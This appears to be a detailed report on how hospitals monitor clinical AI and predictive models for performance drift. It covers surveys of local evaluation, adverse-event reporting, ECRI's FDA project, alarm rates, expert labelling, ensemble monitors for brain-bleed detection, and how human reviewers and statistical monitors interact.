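Hospitals could find local problems that never reach a national database. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system. Only 44% had checked them locally for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to evaluate their models locally.

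These figures are compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that, in 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive models did some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The surveys used different questions, and a hospital could count tracking how often staff open an alert as evaluation without ever measuring accuracy. The rise from 61% to 79% is therefore not good evidence that hospitals are checking more.

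Neither survey includes data on how often hospitals repeat a test, how many cases they use or what they have found. A single local test can show that a model suits a hospital's patients that year, but detecting drift requires at least two comparable measurements, the second taken after the change. The law also excludes administrative software and some clinical decision support software from FDA regulation, so FDA does not regulate many of the tools in the surveys. A hospital's own checks may be the only ones these tools receive.

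### Whether these records could reveal drift

Adverse event reports would respond slowly to a large decline in accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one in 100 of the invented model's wrong answers causes a serious injury, and staff connect one in ten of these injuries with the model and report them. At the normal rate of 500 errors a month, staff would file about six reports a year. If the error rate doubled, the expected number would rise to 12.

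Because the number of reports varies by chance, a test at the 5% level would signal an increase only after at least 11 reports in a year. At the doubled error rate, the probability of reaching 11 in a year is about 65%, and by the end of that year the model would have given 6,000 additional wrong answers. The CUSUM chart described earlier would typically signal after about two days of labeled results.

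A manufacturer that supplies hundreds of hospitals would receive more reports, but it could easily miss a change confined to one of them. FDA's database also does not record how many patients each device has assessed. If reports about a product double, the product may have become less accurate, or twice as many hospitals may have bought it. Publicity can also increase the number of reports, while staff who have learned to ignore a bad model may stop reporting its errors.

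These records can contain individual cases of harm from drift, and an investigator who already suspects a cause may find supporting evidence in them. They are not suitable for measuring how common drift is or for discovering most of it. The public summaries and PCCPs describe what a manufacturer intends to do, and the hospital surveys describe which kinds of checks take place. A record that could reveal drift would contain dated entries for the model's version, its inputs and outputs, and the correct answers for a known set of patients.

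### ECRI's project and its criticism of human review

FDA has commissioned a project that may create something closer to such a record. On November 18, 2026, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, said ECRI had received a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3.

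According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data from actual use, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. A public website will show the results to regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, so the choice of devices will matter a great deal.

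Comparing hospitals could reveal faults that no single hospital would recognize. If a device missed 10% of fractures at nine hospitals and 25% at a tenth, the tenth would have a good reason to examine its scanners and data feeds. The project would need the correct diagnoses as well as the device's outputs to make this comparison. Twelve months is also short for studying drift. If accuracy fell in January, the project would need data from more years to establish whether this happens every year.

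ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to include AI errors. It investigates these reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them, which may encourage them to report again. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that had reached or affected a patient. Neither result gives an error rate without the total number of outputs.

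ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, is skeptical of human review that exists only in name, and gave the example of an X-ray interpreted with AI's help. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but the requirement may offer little protection if she only glances at it. According to Health Data Management, the hospital needs to define what the reviewer should check and then audit whether the check works.

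Such an audit needs a large sample. A sample of 200 reviewed cases from the invented hospital would include about ten errors by the model. If the reviewers had corrected seven of the ten, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 80 errors, which means reviewing about 1,600 cases. The auditors would also have to establish the right answers independently.

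Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide who has the authority to act before they introduce a device. The doctor at the bedside may be able to override one output, but someone else may have to decide whether the whole department should stop using the device and when it is safe to start again. A hospital that has not assigned these decisions could leave the model running even after a correct alarm and a correct complaint.

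## Studies of monitoring and review used together

A hospital can link statistical monitoring and human review in five ways. An alarm can prompt people to investigate, experts can supply the labels a monitor needs, the hospital can count how often doctors disagree with the model, software can send unusual cases to a person, and staff can warn reviewers that something has changed.

Researchers have tested parts of these arrangements, but no study found so far has compared monitoring alone, review alone and both together on the same faults. Any estimate of the gain from combining them therefore rests on assumptions. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) review 136 publications and call such combinations "semi-automated" monitoring. They cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare.

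### Alarms that people investigate

When a drift detector raises an alarm, somebody has to find out why the data have changed. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*. An online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and an alarm reports a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. If the shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers, the fall is harmless and temporary. If a competitor is holding a sale, the model needs retraining. If a software change has corrupted the page counts, engineers should repair the data feed. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs error logs, the marketing calendar and market news to tell them apart.

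For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants found it easy to detect shifts, but in five of the seven sessions they struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. One participant said their measurements were tricky because "they naturally go up or down". Some teams therefore asked business analysts, who follow events from day to day, whether a campaign or a supply problem explained a shift.

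One team compared its model's predictions across groups of customers. A national holiday would affect only some groups, but the predictions had changed in all of them, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data. Another investigation took "a pretty busy two weeks" and led to a changed setting several steps earlier in the data pipeline. The company had a record of such changes, but nobody had linked it to the alarms.

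None of the participants worked in medicine, and the researchers did not check their accounts against actual alarms. Still, health researchers at a 2023 roundtable similarly considered it feasible to measure a shift but much harder to interpret one, according to *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024).

For hospitals, Feng and colleagues recommend a permanent unit of clinicians, administrators, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developers. After an alarm, the unit would draw a cause-and-effect diagram showing possible causes of the fall in performance, grouped by type. It would also join the hospital's mailing lists, so that its members learn of a new treatment policy before the data change.

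A hospital could also write down what its experts know before any alarm occurs. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, propose a method for this called Expert Monitoring:

1. Experts list events that could affect the model, such as a flu season.
2. For each event, they estimate how the inputs would change and how sure they are of the estimate.
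3. When a detector signals, software calculates how well each event explains the new data, compared with no event at all.
4. The engineer on duty sees the best explanations, along with any response that the experts recommended.

Suppose the average age of the invented hospital's patients is normally 60, with a standard deviation of one year from week to week. The experts expect an average of about 64 in a flu season, with a standard deviation of two years. An average of 63 is then about 40 times as likely in a flu season as in an ordinary week. This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and in their simulations Leest and colleagues accepted an explanation when its Bayes factor exceeded five.

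The method worked better in the simulations when the experts' estimates were accurate, or when experts with poor estimates admitted they were unsure. It can identify only events that somebody has thought of. If the average age rose because the maternity ward's records had stopped arriving, the software would still suggest flu, and a busy engineer might accept that and close the case. An option to carry out the recommended response automatically would remove the engineer's chance to object. None of the practitioners in the 2025 focus groups used anything like this method in production.

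### How many alarms are real

Investigators have limited attention, and most alarms may not be worth investigating. Suppose a team runs one test a week with a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives 2.6 false alarms a year. If a harmful shift occurs once every two years and the test catches 80% of such shifts, the team also gets 0.4 real alarms a year. Only about 13% of the alarms are then real, or two of the fifteen that arrive over five years.

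There is a 49% chance that an investigator's first five alarms from one model, spread over 20 months, will all be false. By then she may have stopped looking closely. If the team properly investigates only half of its alarms, it will find 40% of the harmful shifts, even though the test detects 80%. A team with ten such models would get 30 alarms a year, four of them real. At two days each, the investigations would take about a quarter of one person's working year.

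This calculation includes only false alarms caused by chance. Patients, scanners and coding habits also change in ways that do no harm, and some changes, like those Badea and colleagues constructed, don't affect the model's outputs. If four harmless changes a year were as easy to detect as the harmful ones, they would add 3.2 alarms, and the share of alarms that are real would fall to about 6%.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a test miss more harmful shifts. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 35% of a typical test's alarms would be real. The test would catch about 56% of harmful shifts instead of 80%, so it would miss more than twice as many.

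One team in the focus groups investigated only when several signals moved together, such as the number of missing values in an input and the distribution of the predictions. If two signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, and their false alarms are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same week about once every eight years. If each signal also catches 80% of harmful shifts independently, the pair catches 64%, and about 70% of the joint alarms are real. In practice, the reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because a harmless event such as a holiday can move both signals at once.

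### Labels from expert reviewers

A hospital can also use drift alarms to decide when to pay for expert labels. When labels arrive late or are expensive, Kore and colleagues suggest paying for a full evaluation only after a shift has been detected. The invented hospital would need 2,400 expert judgments a year to check 200 cases every month, but only 1,200 to check 400 cases after each of three alarms.

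However, a new drug that leaves the inputs unchanged would trigger no alarm, so no expert would check the model. With the same 1,200 judgments, the hospital could check 50 random cases every month and another 200 after each alarm. The monthly samples would be small compared with the audit samples discussed earlier, but they would usually reveal a doubling of the error rate within about three months.

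The doctors' ordinary case reviews could serve as labels with even less work, by counting an output as correct whenever a doctor accepts it. These labels are biased toward the model. Like an audit by an imperfect expert, they can hide a decline if the doctors catch a smaller share of the errors as the model gets worse.

The hospital can avoid this by having a second expert label a random sample without seeing the model's output. This does not help when the label is a later outcome that the doctors' treatment has altered. It also requires agreement on what counts as correct, which data scientists and business managers lacked in some of Leest and colleagues' focus groups. The data scientists were satisfied if the predictions matched the true frequency of an event, while the managers wanted the model to trigger a certain number of actions.

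Experts can also give a monitor rules to apply to every case. Participants in two of the seven sessions described such rules, for example that a customer's age must lie within a plausible range. One of these teams expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would have treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Much other knowledge was not built into monitors, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". These colleagues complained when an output looked wrong, so the team depended on them to notice and report problems.

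### Counting disagreements

A hospital can detect a fault by counting its doctors' corrections, even if each doctor only corrects her own patients' scores and nobody files a report. Suppose the doctors at the outlying clinic normally overrule 3% of the model's scores, or about six of their 200 cases a month. The clinic then starts sending glucose readings in the wrong unit, and the doctors overrule every bad score, about 100 a month. A program that counts overruled scores by clinic would find about seven in the first two days, compared with the usual fewer than one.

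Counting disagreements works less well when people already disagree with the model often. In Allegheny County, social workers reportedly disagreed with the screening tool's scores about a third of the time. Reliably detecting a rise in disagreement from 33% to 36% takes about 1,540 cases, compared with about 260 for a rise from 3% to 6%.

The number of disagreements between doctors and a model also depends on the doctors. It may rise when new doctors arrive, or fall as doctors get used to the model and stop questioning it. If the model deteriorates while the doctors become more trusting, the number of disagreements can stay the same.

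Errors that doctors and the model share produce no disagreement, and may increase the doctors' trust in the model. In three randomized experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that when people had little information about a model's accuracy, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. A doctor who is confidently wrong about a certain kind of shadow would therefore tend to rely more on a model that makes the same mistake.

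### Sending unusual cases to a person

Software can also compare a deployed model's answers with those of other models and flag disagreements for human review. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for a commercial, FDA-cleared program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Because the hospital can see the program's answers but not how it works, the team trained five neural networks of its own on 18,370 public scans to do the same task. The more of these networks agree with the program, the more a radiologist can trust its answer. When too few agree, the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan as usual.

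The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own institution, 45% of which showed bleeding.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong on 20% of all scans, on 9% of those where all five networks agreed with it and on 35% of the others. Agreement was therefore informative, but the networks still all agreed with 138 of the program's 592 errors (23%). If each network had been wrong independently on 20% of scans, the expected number of such errors would have been less than one. Most of the 138 scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled blood.

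The study's totals imply that 117 of the 138 shared errors were missed hemorrhages. Of the scans all six models called clear, 12% showed bleeding. If only 5% of patients had a hemorrhage, that figure would be about 0.9%. Fang and colleagues warn that doctors could gain false confidence when all the models agree on a wrong answer.

The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeding is. When the program called a scan clear, the monitor advised extra caution only if all five networks disagreed. With bleeding in 5% of patients, this rule led to about 14 unnecessary reviews and caught about four missed hemorrhages per 1,000 scans. Fang and colleagues consider this unfavorable because the percentage of false alarms exceeds the gain in accuracy. That comparison treats an unnecessary review as equal to a missed hemorrhage, which few patients would accept. However, the estimated gain assumes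 that radiologists always read the flagged scans correctly.

Fang and colleagues also suggest updating the networks as patients and scanners change, and tracking the networks' agreement over time as a sign of drift, but they tested neither idea. If a new scanner caused the program and all five networks to make the same errors, their agreement would stay high.

Other monitors look only for inputs that differ from the training data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested three of these on a model that classifies skin lesions. They set each monitor to accept 95% of familiar images. In the invented hospital, this setting would send 500 ordinary cases a month to a human reviewer. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours.

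The two better monitors caught at least 95% of photographs of faces and of everyday objects such as cars and cats, which a person would also immediately notice don't belong. On another collection of skin lesion images, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the best monitor caught only 26% of the images. The accuracy of a model that detects Parkinson's disease from movement fell from 82% to 27% on healthy people imitating patients, and the better monitors caught at least 98% of those recordings.

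### Faults that both safeguards miss

Combining two safeguards helps most when they miss different faults. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of faults and reviewers miss 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In general,

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.245, or about 32%. The reviewers then miss 81% of the faults that get past the monitor, so adding them lowers the share of missed faults only from 40% to 32%.

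The correlation between the two safeguards' misses can also be negative. An input monitor can't detect a new drug that leaves the inputs unchanged, but a doctor who knows about the drug can. A gradual increase in older patients is easy for a monitor to detect and hard for a doctor to notice. If every fault were one of these two types, the safeguards together might miss almost nothing. Faint abnormalities on scans raise the correlation, because they are difficult for both doctors and models.

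Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for drift. By the formula used earlier for audits, it would take about 75 faults to distinguish a joint miss rate of 20% from one of 32%. A hospital with one harmful shift every two years would need 150 years to observe that many. Researchers would have to pool data from many hospitals or create faults on purpose. They could safely test a monitor on a corrupted copy of the live data. To test reviewers, they would have to show them the resulting wrong scores, so they would need to use past cases to avoid harming patients.

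### Warning reviewers about a shift

A hospital that knows its model has become less reliable can warn the people who use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes general warnings, such as the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, from descriptions of the situations in which an AI tends to fail. If a new drug causes the model to overestimate risk in patients who will receive the drug, the hospital could tell doctors to be careful with the model, or it could describe that specific error. The specific warning lets doctors keep trusting the model for other patients.

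A general warning can add about as many errors as it removes. Suppose it leads doctors at the hypothetical hospital to catch 70% of the model's 500 monthly errors instead of 50%, but also to reverse 2% of its 9,500 correct outputs instead of 1%. Each month, they would correct 100 more errors and introduce 95 more.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found signs of this trade-off. In a task about art, misleading AI advice lowered people's accuracy from 51% to 34%. Those who coped best with the misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right. The pattern was weaker among professionals judging dermatology cases, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 44%. In another part of the study, the researchers lowered the quality of the AI's advice partway through a task. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted.

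Training can have a similar side effect. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether an exercise in finding a model's faults would help people rely on it more appropriately. The exercise reduced their reliance overall but did not make it more selective.

Information about each case may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people's decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations made little difference. But confidence scores are useful only if they fall when the model is likely to be wrong, and they may stay just as high for patients for whom its predictions are no longer reliable.

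In an online experiment, Park and colleagues showed 192 members of the public simulated results from health apps, with and without a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the input resembled the training data. People trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less, and the scores also affected their willingness to make a medical decision.

Afterwards, the participants tried to pick out the inputs the model could handle. The overlap between their choices and the right answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data, so they had probably learned something about what a usable input looks like. However, the decisions were hypothetical. The researchers also did not assign the scores to inputs at random, so some participants may simply have distrusted an input that looked wrong.

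Deciding when to warn doctors is also difficult. If the hospital passed on every alarm from the weekly test, thirteen out of fifteen warnings would be false. If it investigated each alarm first, doctors would keep using the model in the meantime, even when it was faulty.

### When one safeguard weakens the other

A familiarity score can reassure users when the model is unreliable. Park and colleagues designed their scale so that any input the monitor accepted scored at least 90. On the second collection of skin images, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, but even the best monitor accepted 74% of the images. Users would therefore have seen scores of 90 or more on most of these images, and might have been less careful than they would have been without the score.

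Reviewers can also make a monitor less effective by wrongly attributing an alarm to a harmless event, which leaves the fault uncorrected. One focus group participant described a model that adapted to a temporary event through retraining and performed worse once the event ended. An analyst who knew the event was temporary could have prevented this, but only if consulted before the retraining.

Reviewers may also relax because they know a monitor is running. Suppose reviewers miss 50% of faults when working alone and 70% when relying on a monitor that itself misses 40%. If the reviewers' misses are independent of the monitor's, this reliance raises the share of faults that both miss from 20% to 28%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 39%, so the reviewers catch almost nothing that the monitor misses.
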